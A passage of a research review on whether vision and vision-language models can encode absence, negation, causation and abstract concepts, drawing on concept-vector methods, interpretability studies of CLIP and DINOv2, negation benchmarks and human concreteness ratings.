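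The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an image of a tiger must have a definite number of stripes, whereas a description need not specify one. Westerhoff thinks pictures can be less definite than this. He distinguishes a painting, which is a physical object, from a picture, which many paintings may share. Each painting of the Annunciation puts the angel on one side of Mary or the other, but "the picture of the Annunciation" has no fixed side. That may be a good account of how people talk about pictures, but it doesn't help with an image model, whose input is one definite array of pixels.

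The concept set can supply the generality instead. Westerhoff defines the disjunction of two pictures as what they have in common, so a peach on a table and a peach on a chair yield just the peach. Similarly, triangles of many shapes, sizes and colours have little in common except being triangles. But every triangle is also a polygon, so if the negative set consists of random photographs, the vector may stand for "polygon" or even "line drawing". To rule these out, the user needs squares and pentagons in the same style among the negatives. Berkeley required the reasoner to ignore the particular features, but a linear classifier will use any feature that separates the two sets.

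### Relations, change, cause and possibility

A photograph can show a dog to the left of a cat, but isolating the relation is harder because the photograph also shows a dog, a cat and two animals side by side. Mirror images of the same photographs can serve as the negative set, so that both sets contain the same animals and differ mainly in their order. This works only if the network encodes the order, and developers often train image classifiers on randomly mirrored pictures so that left and right make no difference. The method also fails for "left of" in general, because any picture with two things side by side has one to the left of the other, and so does its mirror image.

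Showing change over time usually takes more than one picture. A photograph of a half-open door looks the same whether someone is opening or closing it, but two consecutive frames can show the direction. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) built a small network, modelled on a circuit in the fruit fly, that takes two consecutive frames and responds to left-to-right movement only when there is no right-to-left movement. A still-image model could at best detect traces of movement, such as blur.

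A sequence of pictures can also suggest a cause. In Westerhoff's example, a comic strip shows a hammer striking a vase, the vase shattering and a cat waking up. Readers assume that each event causes the next. But if the artist inserts a picture revealing that the shattering was on a television screen, readers can no longer infer that it woke the cat. Westerhoff concludes that the pictures don't logically imply the cause, because extra information never cancels a logical implication. Readers supply the causal link from their knowledge of hammers, vases and cats.

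Particular causes may leave visible traces. A vase hit with a hammer might break differently from one that fell, so a user who knows what happened to each vase could build a concept set for "broken by a hammer". A set for "cause" itself is much harder to build, because the ideal negative examples would be sequences in which the same events follow each other by coincidence. The more closely these match the causal sequences, the fewer visible differences there are between the two sets, and a perfect match would leave none.

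Possibility has no set of negative examples, for a different reason. Whatever a camera records has happened and is therefore possible, so no photograph can serve as an example of the impossible. Using drawings of impossible staircases as the negative examples would define a style of drawing instead. A narrower concept such as "could fall" allows a contrast, such as between glasses at the edge of a table and glasses in the middle, but the resulting vector would represent position, which is the evidence that a glass could fall.

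Researchers have rarely tested image models for these concepts. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, found that earlier work had mostly covered static attributes of images and their regions. Even the first use of TCAV on video used objects as concepts rather than patterns of movement. There is much more evidence about absence than about the others.

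### Absence inside image models

Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a source of positive input and a negative weight from a detector for the concept. Suppose a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters computes 3 × (red fur) − 2 × (spaniel snout). Its activation is 3 for a red-furred dog without a spaniel's snout and 1 for a red-furred dog with one.

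They looked for this effect in classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel in a network's final layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. In VGG19, an older network, the values were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, a newer type of network, with values of −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24. The large gap between random and chosen patches in the first two networks suggests active suppression, although some drop is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the patches. In the examples they inspected, the suppressing patches often came from closely related classes, such as another breed of dog.

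A TCAV score near 0 can show the same thing. If spaniel snouts lower the setter score, testing "spaniel snout" on setter pictures should give a score near 0. However, the user has to think of spaniels, which do not appear in any of those pictures. Methods that highlight parts of the input also miss features that are absent from it, so Hesse and colleagues also compute the setter score's sensitivity on pictures of other classes.

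An experiment with skin lesions shows that a network can use the absence of a feature as evidence. The researchers trained networks on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. An existing correction, which penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, raised accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when the researchers put patches beside malignant lesions, the corrected network classified only 17% of those lesions correctly, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised this figure to 43% and accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

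*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a similar result in DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 features from the model's activations for each small region of a picture. They examined which features a linear classifier relied on to recognise ImageNet classes. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" features.

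An Elsewhere feature for rabbits means roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". This involves a negation about a single region, but the feature is still evidence that the picture contains a rabbit. It disappears when the researchers mask the rabbit, whereas a neuron that encodes the absence of rabbits would become more active. Users could easily misread an Elsewhere feature, because a map of where it is active suggests that the classifier relies on the background. The evidence consists mainly of example maps and masking, so it is unclear how common these features are.

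### Negation in vision-language models

Vision-language models accept the word "no" as input, but CLIP still handles negation poorly. In one NegBench task, a model chooses the correct description of a picture from four options, such as "This image includes a cat but not a dog". On questions built from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the original CLIP was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This was the best result among the models that Alhamoud and colleagues compared. On a second collection, it scored 82% when the correct option only affirmed something and 3% when it only denied something. A score so far below chance points to a systematic error. The models tend to match the objects that a description mentions and ignore the "no", so they tend to choose "no cat" for a picture of a cat. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

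CLIP's text encoder does represent negation, however. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) adapted TCAV to find a direction for negation in the encoder's activations. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones by their activations. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on new captions. Shifting the activations of negated search queries in this direction raised the share of queries whose top image was correct from 44.9% to 54.3%, which suggests that CLIP had encoded negation without making full use of it. But the direction was found in the text encoder, where negation is expressed in words, so it does not show that the image encoder represents absence.

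Sammani and colleagues also criticise NegBench's other main task, finding the right picture for a negated caption. Many pictures may fit "a kitchen with no person", but the benchmark counts only one as correct. When the researchers had another model judge the results, CLIP's top picture matched the non-negated part of the caption in 47.2% of cases and the whole caption, including the negation, in 40.3%, so most of the failures were unrelated to negation.

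Other vision-language models besides CLIP also struggle with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions about pictures and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. Accuracy on the negated questions first fell and then rose as the models got larger.

*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) greatly improves CLIP's multiple-choice results without retraining it. A small text model identifies which object a description says is absent, and CLIP then measures the evidence, e, that the object is present. The denial scores 2c − e, where c is a fixed reference level. With c = 0.20, "no chair" scores 0.10 when the evidence for a chair is strong (0.30) and 0.28 when it is weak (0.12). A second version sets the reference level by comparing the four options. The table gives the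 percentage of COCO questions answered correctly, grouped by what the correct option does.

| Method | Only affirms | Only denies | Does both | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.1 | 6.8 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| CLIP retrained on negated captions | 73.1 | 33.2 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Fixed reference | 76.8 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| Reference from the options | 76.6 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

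The method works for the same reason that a user can test for "no dog" with pictures of dogs. CLIP only has to detect the chair, and a formula outside CLIP negates the result. Pokhrel and colleagues acknowledge that weak evidence for a chair does not prove that there is none, because the chair may be small or partly hidden. Other kinds of negation require more than detecting objects. To judge "a skier not looking at the camera", a model has to find the skier and work out where they are looking.

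## What makes a concept abstract, and what do pictures of it have in common?

Absence and cause are hard to show in a picture because of their logical form, while love and equality are hard to show because they are abstract. Researchers use "abstract" in at least three ways. It can mean that nobody can see, hear or touch the thing, as with truth, or that the concept is general, as with animal, which covers fish, dogs and zebras. *Specificity ratings for Italian data* reports that cognitive scientists usually mean the first and computer scientists the second. The third use comes from work on neural networks, where the 2017 TCAV paper calls objects more abstract than colours, which a network can already separate well in its early layers.

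A concept can be abstract in one of these senses without being abstract in the others. "Restorative justice", an example from *Beyond concreteness*, is more specific than "justice" but no easier to see. In *On abstraction*, Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) measured concreteness and specificity separately for more than 13,000 nouns. "Justice" and "banana" differ in concreteness, while "furniture" and "rocking chair" differ in specificity. In *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task*, people processed specific concepts faster than general ones, which is further evidence that the two are distinct.

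Only the first sense of "abstract" makes example pictures hard to find, because a concept such as truth has nothing visible to photograph. For a general concept such as "animal", a user can photograph many different animals, much as triangles of many shapes can stand for triangles in general. For a concept that a network computes late, the user can test a late layer.

### Concreteness and imageability

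Psychologists measure abstractness in the first sense by asking people to rate words. In *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman collected ratings from over 4,000 people on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They told raters that someone can point to a couch or show a picture of one, but that there is no simple way to demonstrate justice. "Equality" scored 1.41, "loving" 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, although more of the raters had probably experienced love than sailing. The ratings form two peaks, one for abstract and one for concrete words, which some researchers take as a sign that these are different kinds of concept rather than the ends of one scale.

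Brysbaert and colleagues told the raters to consider all the senses, but the raters mostly thought of sight and touch. "Deafening" scored 1.41, as low as "equality". This bias matters little for testing an image model, because a deafening noise is also hard to photograph. Someone testing a model that takes sound as input would need different ratings.

Imageability is a related measure of how easily a word calls up a mental image. The psychologist Allan Paivio and his colleagues introduced these ratings in 1968, giving "apple" as an example of a word that easily arouses an image and "fact" as one that does not. *Measuring inconsistencies can lead you forward* (Dellantonio, Mulatti and colleagues, 2014) recounts that imageability and concreteness correlated at 0.83 across 925 nouns, and that many researchers have since treated them as interchangeable. But Paivio's team noticed that words for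 emotions often scored high on imageability and low on concreteness. Dellantonio and colleagues think this is because the instructions mentioned any "sensory experience", so raters also counted feelings inside the body. They found the same pattern for other words related to bodily states. If they are right, a high imageability rating for an emotion may reflect how easily people recall the feeling, which doesn't help a user who needs photographs of it.

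Concreteness and imageability can also differ because a concept has stock pictures. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of chemistry, an abstract concept that people usually picture as test tubes. They looked for words with fairly low concreteness and at least moderate imageability, which excluded "dog" as too concrete and "truth" as too hard to picture. This left 1,355 concepts, and they collected about 200 icons for each. People rated how closely the icons were related to their concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.86, compared with 1.85 for random pairs.

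An abstract concept can have many pictures that people accept, but those pictures may not be examples of the concept. A test tube calls chemistry to mind, but a chemist can do chemistry without one by writing equations on a whiteboard, and a test tube can be used to hold flowers.

Imageability is also a poor guide to how well a picture can convey an abstract word. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) had six image generators depict 150 abstract Chinese words and scored whether each picture expressed the main parts of the word's meaning. The scores correlated with people's imageability ratings at only 0.215. "Dream" scored 0.98 out of 1, and "excuse" scored 0.17. An excuse depends on what somebody says and why, so a picture of two people talking leaves out most of what makes something an excuse.

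### What people have in mind

Psychologists disagree about what people have in mind when they think of an abstract concept, and their theories imply different things about what a picture could capture. Much of the debate began with the finding that people process and remember concrete words better than abstract ones. *A Future of Words* calls this advantage robust, although some studies that controlled for the words' emotional tone did not find it.

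Paivio explained the advantage of concrete words with his dual coding theory, in which the mind has one system for language and another for imagery. "Banana" activates both, whereas "truth" activates mainly the verbal system and so has less support in memory. On this theory, an artist drawing truth has no mental image to copy and has to rely on a convention or an association. According to a rival theory, concrete words have the advantage because people can more easily think of a situation in which a word like "banana" would come up.

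Lawrence Barsalou and other supporters of embodied cognition hold that people understand concepts by partly re-enacting what they have perceived and done. *Processing abstract concepts through interaction* describes this account as powerful for concrete concepts but hard to apply to abstract ones, which don't refer to anything people can perceive directly. One response is to include emotions and other mental states in what people re-enact. On this view, a photograph of a couple could show the visible part of a situation involving love, but not how it feels to be in it.

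In Anna Borghi and her colleagues' theory, called Words As social Tools, abstract concepts rely on language, social interaction and inner experience as well as on the senses (Borghi, Mazzuca and colleagues, 2021, *Abstract Words as Social Tools*). A child can learn a good deal about bananas by handling them, but Fini and Borghi (2019) argue in *Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning* that learners need other people's help to master the complex meanings of abstract concepts.

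*Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2023), a survey of image classification, takes its definition of abstract concepts from this line of research. Concepts such as violence and freedom refer to complex situations rather than a single bounded object, and their content varies more from person to person than that of concrete concepts. If so, pictures of freedom should have less in common than pictures of bananas do.

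### A thousand nouns in pictures

To test this expectation, Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024), in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, used the concreteness ratings to select 500 highly abstract nouns, with scores below 2, and 500 highly concrete ones, with scores of at least 4.85. For each noun, they collected up to 25 pictures from Bing and up to 500 from a public collection of Flickr photographs that users had tagged with the noun.

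The abstract nouns had far fewer Flickr photographs than the concrete ones. Only 151 abstract nouns had 500 photographs, compared with 463 concrete nouns. This somewhat supports Li's view that abstract concepts have too little data. But 304 of the abstract nouns had at least 100 photographs, more than the 60 examples that Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend for a CAV, so most of them had enough pictures for a test.

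Tater and colleagues measured how much the pictures of a noun had in common. They compared each picture with all the others from the same source, found the most similar ones (its nearest neighbours), and counted how many belonged to the same noun. The result depends on what is compared, so they did this with simple features such as colour and with the activations of a Vision Transformer. The table gives the percentage of a picture's 25 nearest neighbours that shared its noun, using up to 25 pictures per noun.

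| Features compared | Bing, abstract | Bing, concrete | Flickr, abstract | Flickr, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| Detected objects | 2.25 | 3.19 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Vision Transformer | 2.83 | 26.44 | 3.71 | 6.67 |

With the Vision Transformer, a Bing picture of a concrete noun had between six and seven neighbours from the same noun, while a picture of an abstract noun usually had one or none. Still, the 2.83% for abstract nouns is well above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 nouns and 25 pictures of each. Pictures of the same abstract noun therefore do have something in common, but we can't tell from the percentage what it is or whether it has anything to do with the concept.

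The large gap between concrete and abstract nouns appears only with the Vision Transformer, and mainly on Bing. One likely reason is that the network was trained to classify objects from ImageNet. Only 36 of the nouns were among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but this training probably still leads the network to group pictures by the objects in them, which favours concrete nouns. Bing also tends to return typical pictures of a banana, whereas a Flickr user may tag any photograph in which a banana appears.

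On Flickr, abstract nouns even did better than concrete ones on colour and most other simple features. Tater and colleagues suggest that simple features may be more distinctive for individual abstract concepts. Another possible explanation is that a rare tag often comes from one person tagging a whole album, so the photographs share a place and time of day.

The researchers also tried to predict a noun's concreteness from how much its pictures varied. They measured the similarity between all pairs of pictures of the noun and trained a model on a summary of these similarities. With simple features combined, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings for the Bing pictures, but only 0.30 for the Flickr photographs, which ordinary people had tagged.

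Pictures of concrete nouns also varied widely. Even in the best case, nearly three quarters of a picture's neighbours belonged to a different noun, and on Flickr more than nine in ten did. Some of these mismatches are reasonable, such as a picture of laundry that resembles one of a shirt. But pictures of the same visible thing can look different overall.

The results have limited implications for TCAV because nearest neighbours depend on everything in a picture, while a CAV is a single direction. Pictures of bananas on a tree and bananas in a bowl may be far apart in activation space and still share a "banana" direction. Likewise, a low percentage for "equality" does not prove that its pictures have no direction in common. Judging that requires looking at why the pictures differ.

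### Five reasons why the pictures differ

Tater and colleagues examined cases in which a picture's neighbours came from other nouns and identified five common reasons:

1. The word has several senses. "Cone" and "generation" are examples, and 650 of the 918 nouns they checked in a dictionary database had more than one sense.
2. The physical context differs, as with bananas on a tree and bananas on their own.
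3. A picture comes from popular culture. A search for "inception" finds the film, and one for "office" finds the television series *The Office*.
4. People depict the same idea in different ways. Equality is an example, but so is paper.
5. The concept is hard to depict at all, as with "intention" and "idealist". Many of these pictures simply contain the written word.

They then showed 13 people pairs of pictures for 18 of the nouns and asked why the pictures differed. Twelve chose physical context as the reason for the bananas. For "intention", where people could give several reasons, 10 of the 16 answers were that the word is hard to depict. Agreement was lower for many other nouns. Overall, it was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

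Some of these reasons are more serious than others for someone building a concept set. The user can remove pictures that show the wrong sense of a word or come from a film. Varied contexts are useful because they make the vector less likely to represent a background. The last two reasons are harder to deal with. If one picture of equality shows a pair of scales and another shows a row of hands, removing either makes the set more uniform but doesn't define equality any better. Pictures of the word "intention", like a photograph of the printed word "love", are only examples of lettering.

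In another experiment, nine people described what they saw in some of the pictures, giving three to five one-word answers each. One picture for "equality" showed six hands in different colours. Of the 39 answers, 27 referred to the colours and none was "equality". The picture for "mortality" was a map, and nearly everyone described it as one. The picture for "courage" was a photograph of skydiving, and the most common answers were "sky" and "fly".

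The task partly explains these answers, since it asked people what the picture depicted, not what it meant. Among the concrete nouns, "banana" was the most common answer for the picture of bananas, but people described the picture of an office as chairs, tables and windows, and nobody answered simply "office". The picture for "accountancy", an abstract noun, led to only 10 different answers, fewer than any of the concrete nouns in the published lists. Most people mentioned coins, pens or a calculator. As with chemistry, pictures of accountancy are easy to describe consistently, but people describe them as something other than the concept.

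### People whose occupation does not show

A concept can be invisible even when the thing it refers to is easy to see. A photograph of a philanthropist usually won't show that the person gives money away. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) found many such cases among the 2,832 categories of people in the full version of ImageNet. They first set aside 1,593 categories whose names were offensive or could cause offence. Crowd workers then rated the remaining 1,239 by how easily they could form a mental image of each, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy).

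The median was 2.60, and only 158 categories scored 4 or more, among them "rock star" (4.86) and "skier" (4.50). Yang and colleagues recommended against training recognition models on the other 1,081, which included "hobbyist" (1.20) and "job candidate" (2.64). Those 1,081 categories had 443,547 images, more than three quarters of the images in the rated categories.

When ImageNet was built, annotators checked these images and agreed that each showed its category. Yang and colleagues give several reasons why annotators could agree on categories that are so hard to see. With so many candidate images, a few were likely to pass even a strict check. People also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a certain thing. The most important reason may be that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for any query. One can't always tell from a photograph whether someone is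 Bahamian, but a search finds people in traditional Bahamian costume, and annotators accept them.

A user who collects a concept set from a search engine faces the same problem. The pictures may fit the label and look consistent because the search left out people who don't match the stereotype. In ImageNet, this also affected categories with high ratings. Pictures of mothers mostly showed women holding children, and pictures of beekeepers mostly showed people with bees, although a person is still a beekeeper when away from the bees.

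The ratings have weaknesses. Workers gave "daughter" a perfect 5.0, but the only visible sign of being someone's daughter is being female. Yang and colleagues suspect that raters thought of their own daughters. Unfamiliar words also scored lower. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, received 1.70, compared with 3.36 for "peasant". Pictures of a low-rated concept can still share a common feature. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5, but a classifier recognised 89% of its test images because many showed ancient artefacts instead of people.

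### How far people agree on abstract labels

Recognition, the first of the five conditions for a concept to be expressible, depends on agreement between viewers. *AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025) measured this agreement for abstract concepts in 675 Flickr photographs. Five people each named three concepts that a photograph conveyed. Only about 10% of the concepts named for a photograph came from more than one person. This figure somewhat understates the agreement, because it counts synonyms such as "calm" and "tranquillity" as different concepts.

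Agreement was also low when people were given the concepts. For 63 of the photographs, five people rated whether the image represented a given concept strongly, moderately, weakly or not at all. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be about where "moderately" ends and "strongly" begins, but people also differed in what they saw, and many of their explanations drew on personal experience.

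People were more consistent when they compared concepts with each other. Tater and colleagues showed participants a photograph with four concepts and asked which represented it best and which worst. When they split the answers randomly into halves and scored each half separately, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. This is high, but the scores are averages over many answers, so two large groups can produce nearly the same ranking even if individuals disagree a good deal. The result means that people collectively find some abstract labels more fitting than others, which is weaker than agreeing that a certain photograph shows mercy.

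Pictures made to convey a concept may produce more agreement among viewers than ordinary photographs do. In the study by Wang and colleagues, three people independently scored 90 of the generated images, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.62. Agreement was easier because the images ranged from clear successes to complete failures and the raters knew which word each image was supposed to express.

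Someone who collects pictures for "loyalty" knows what they are meant to show, and may overestimate how clearly they show it. A colleague who sees the set without its label and writes down what the pictures have in common can better judge what the set defines.

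## How do vision models recognise abstract concepts?

People agree only loosely on which abstract concept a picture conveys, but a model may still have learned to connect certain pictures with "anger" or "freedom". If it has, a method like TCAV could detect that connection. This concerns two of the five conditions for expressibility: whether the model encodes the concept and whether its output depends on it.

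Researchers have long sorted image content into three tiers. In the scheme that Martinez Pandiani and Presutti draw from this work, colours, edges and textures are at the bottom, objects, people and places are in the middle, and emotions, symbols and abstract concepts are at the top. Their survey found that massive datasets had been of limited help in classifying images by abstract concepts, which counts against Li's view that such concepts mainly need more data. They also stress that features from the middle tier are important. These features may matter because models recognise an abstract concept by first recognising concrete things.

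### From fire to "angry"

Ding and colleagues tested this idea in CLIP. The captions in CLIP's training data consist mostly of concrete words, so the model has relatively little opportunity to learn abstract ones. Even so, vision transformers, the type of network that CLIP uses for images, recognise some abstract concepts better than chance. The researchers hypothesise that the network does this by first detecting concrete concepts. An icon for "angry" might contain flames, a face and a reddish colour, and the network's features for these would raise its score for "angry".

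Linguists call this kind of link metonymy. One thing stands for another from the same situation or subject, as when "Hollywood" stands for the film industry. Ding and colleagues call a chain of features that works this way a metonymic circuit.

The study collected 269,610 icons for its 1,355 abstract but picturable words. Icons have little background, so fewer irrelevant details could explain a prediction. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, listed what each icon contained and sorted the items into four types: perceptual properties such as colour and shape, objects, abstract ideas, and visible writing. People who checked these ten-item lists against the icons could not find 0.68 of the items on average, compared with 8.36 when the list came from a random concept.

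The researchers then traced 3,000 icons through CLIP. A thousand had no written label, a thousand consisted mainly of the label, and a thousand combined the label with pictures. CLIP compared each icon with the abstract words in the study's vocabulary for that icon's group. It ranked the correct word first for 74.3% of the icons and in the top five for 91.6%.

This shows that CLIP can connect many icons with the right abstract word. However, CLIP chose from a limited list, which is much easier than finding the right word among all English words. Two thirds of the icons also had the answer written on them, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well CLIP recognises abstract concepts from pictures alone.

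### Tracing a prediction backwards

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, 768 of them in the version of CLIP tested here. Each layer exchanges information between patches and then passes each patch through a small network called an MLP. Single numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret, so Ding and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP that is built from features, only some of which are active at a time. For an input x it computes

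z = TopK(Wx + b), MLP(x) ≈ Dz + c.

Here z lists the activations of 49,152 features. TopK keeps the 1,024 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the fixed vector that one feature adds to the output. Training sets W, b, D and c. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder approximates a step of the computation, so researchers can use it in place of that step. When they replaced all 12 MLPs with transcoders, CLIP's accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

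The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s,

where a_s and a_t are the two activations. If the "fire" feature has an activation of 2, and the score for "angry" rises by 1.5 for each unit of "fire", the contribution is 3. This resembles TCAV's conceptual sensitivity, which also uses a gradient. However, a feature that is inactive in the picture contributes nothing here, while TCAV can find that a class score would rise if a missing concept were added.

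Ding and colleagues find the most important features with a measure they call MassFlow. They start with one unit of credit at the score for the abstract word and pass it backwards, dividing each feature's credit among earlier features in proportion to their positive contributions. Suppose the score for "angry" receives 3 from "fire" and 1 from "red", while "fire" receives 2 from "red" and 1 from "pointed shape". "Fire" gets 0.75 of the credit and "red" gets 0.25 directly. Two thirds of the credit for "fire", or 0.5, then goes to "red", which brings its total to 0.75. The credits for all the features add up to more than 1 because the method counts the same credit again at each step back.

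To name each feature, the researchers measured how closely its activation correlated with the presence of each listed item across other icons for the same abstract word, then kept only the items that appeared in the icon under study. A name such as "fire" is therefore an estimate based on correlations, and a feature that responds to any orange, pointed shape could receive the same name.

### What the circuits contain

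The circuits were less orderly than the progression the hypothesis suggests, from colours to objects to the abstract concept. Perceptual features carried the largest share of the flow in every layer, while the shares of objects, abstract ideas and writing rose gradually with depth. Some paths led through objects, and others consisted almost entirely of perceptual features. The features' similarity in meaning to the abstract word did not always rise steadily along a path either. It peaked early on some paths and fell before rising again on others.

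To check whether the links made sense, people judged how strongly contributing items related to the abstract word. For 74.6% of the links on which a majority agreed, they found a relation specific to that word, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired the items with the wrong word. The 74.6% includes more than metonymy:

| Relation to the abstract word | Share of links |
|---|---|
| Metonymic: a specific cue from the same thing, event or situation | 45.6% |
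| Literal: names the concept or a type of it | 21.3% |
| By convention or comparison | 7.7% |

The comparison with wrong words is also a fairly easy test to pass. Designers put flames on an icon for "angry" because people associate flames with anger, so almost anything in the icon is likely to fit "angry" better than it fits an unrelated word. A comparison with items from the same icon that contributed little would show more clearly whether CLIP relies specifically on the metonymic ones.

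There is better evidence that CLIP uses the circuits as a whole. Ding and colleagues added random noise to features that together carried half the traced flow. At the second-highest of four noise levels, the probability of the correct label fell to about a seventh of its original value, for example from 70% to 10%. Adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit had almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison because most features are inactive for any given icon.

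In a more demanding experiment, the researchers disabled everything except the circuit. The circuit alone recovered no more of the correct word's score than a random set of features of the same size. When they also restored the most active 4% of the other features, the score returned to 98% of its original value. With a random set in place of the circuit, restoring the same share of other features recovered less than a quarter of the score. CLIP therefore needs both the circuit and features outside it.

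Both experiments selected features by their flow, regardless of their names, so neither experiment isolates the role of "fire". A direct test of the metonymic hypothesis would disable only the features for fire and measure how much the score for "angry" falls.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the circuits just reflect which words appear together in captions. If they did, items that often occur in captions with "angry" should carry the most flow for "angry". The average correlation between co-occurrence and flow was only 0.06 to 0.08, and they conclude that caption statistics do not adequately explain the circuits. That seems right for pairs of words, but CLIP learns from pairs of pictures and captions. A picture of flames captioned "angry customer" could teach it to link fire with anger even though the caption never mentions fire.

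### Pictures that contain the word

In CLIP, many paths for icons with writing went from perceptual features to text features, and these paths formed a clearly separate group. One path for the word "bang" ran from black strokes through features for a bright cartoon style to a feature for lettering. Paths to text features were much weaker in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, studied where in a network a written word becomes linked to the thing it names. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 143 kinds of object from the activations for photographs, then tested them on images of the written names. They also trained classifiers on the written names and tested them on photographs. In a large version of CLIP, recognition of photographs improved steeply from about 40% of the way through the network,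 and recognition of written words from about 60%. Classifiers trained on one type of image worked on the other only in roughly the last tenth of the network. In a DINO model of similar size, they hardly transferred.

In CLIP's deepest layers, a picture of a horse was closer to the written word "horse" than to "house", so the model was not just matching similar spellings. The words tested were names of visible things, and abstract words may behave differently. If they don't, CLIP's deepest layers can represent a photograph of the printed word "love" by the meaning of the word as well as its lettering. A concept vector from an earlier layer would still mostly represent the lettering.

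Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI had seen signs of this connection in individual neurons several years earlier. Their paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) described neurons in CLIP that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responded to Spider-Man, to photographs of spiders and to the written word "spider". The connection also made CLIP easy to mislead. When the researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

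### From icons to photographs

The circuits may not apply to ordinary photographs. Designers make icons recognisable by using conventions, such as flames for anger, but photographs of angry people rarely include flames. Because Ding and colleagues left out words as hard to picture as "truth", their results cover only abstract concepts that have standard pictures, and do not show whether CLIP encodes the others.

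Studies of photographs have found much weaker structure. Ding and colleagues cite *Evaluating Textual and Visual Semantic Neighborhoods of Abstract and Concrete Concepts* (2025), in which Sven Naber, Diego Frassinelli and Sabine Schulte im Walde compared the nouns that are close together in a vision transformer with those that are close together in text. For abstract nouns, these groupings matched better than chance when the researchers combined several images of each noun, but the structure in the vision transformer was weak.

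A single picture is an even less reliable guide. In the study of a thousand nouns, the pictures most similar to a picture of an abstract noun rarely belonged to the same noun. Tater and colleagues used the variation among a noun's pictures to tell whether the noun was abstract or concrete. Simple features such as colour and texture, combined, worked better for this than the activations of a vision transformer. A model could therefore separate pictures of abstract and concrete nouns without encoding what any of the abstract nouns mean.

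### How well multimodal models do

CLIP can only score how well a picture matches a text. Newer multimodal models are language models that also take in images, so they can answer questions about what a picture conveys. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, 2026) presents a test of 2,000 generated pictures that suggest a concept without showing it directly. One picture for "age" contains an elderly man and an hourglass with a child inside, and the other answer choices are "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability".

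People chose the intended answer 86.9% of the time. The best of nine models, InternVL3 78B, chose it 65.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better.

The results also depended on how the picture suggested the concept. In a sample of 250 questions, Ghosh and colleagues distinguished between symbols (such as a dove for peace), cultural associations, and objects that merely tend to occur in the same setting.

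| Type of association | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 76.3% | 92.1% |
| Cultural | 66.6% | 88.3% |
| Shared setting | 54.5% | 75.2% |

Both groups had the most difficulty with settings that fit more than one concept. For example, a projector, a pointer and a whiteboard fit teaching and a business presentation equally well. Some of the errors therefore come from ambiguous pictures rather than a failure to encode the concept.

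Models do better when there is no single correct answer. Tater and colleagues had two models, LLaVA and Qwen, name three abstract concepts for each of 675 Flickr photographs, as people had done. About 24% of LLaVA's concepts and 30% of Qwen's matched one that any of five people had named for the same photograph. For 63 of the photographs, other people then compared about ten of the proposed concepts, without knowing which came from a model. Most of these concepts came only from people, but those ranked first for just 13 photographs, compared with 24 for concepts that only models had proposed and 26 for concepts that both had proposed.

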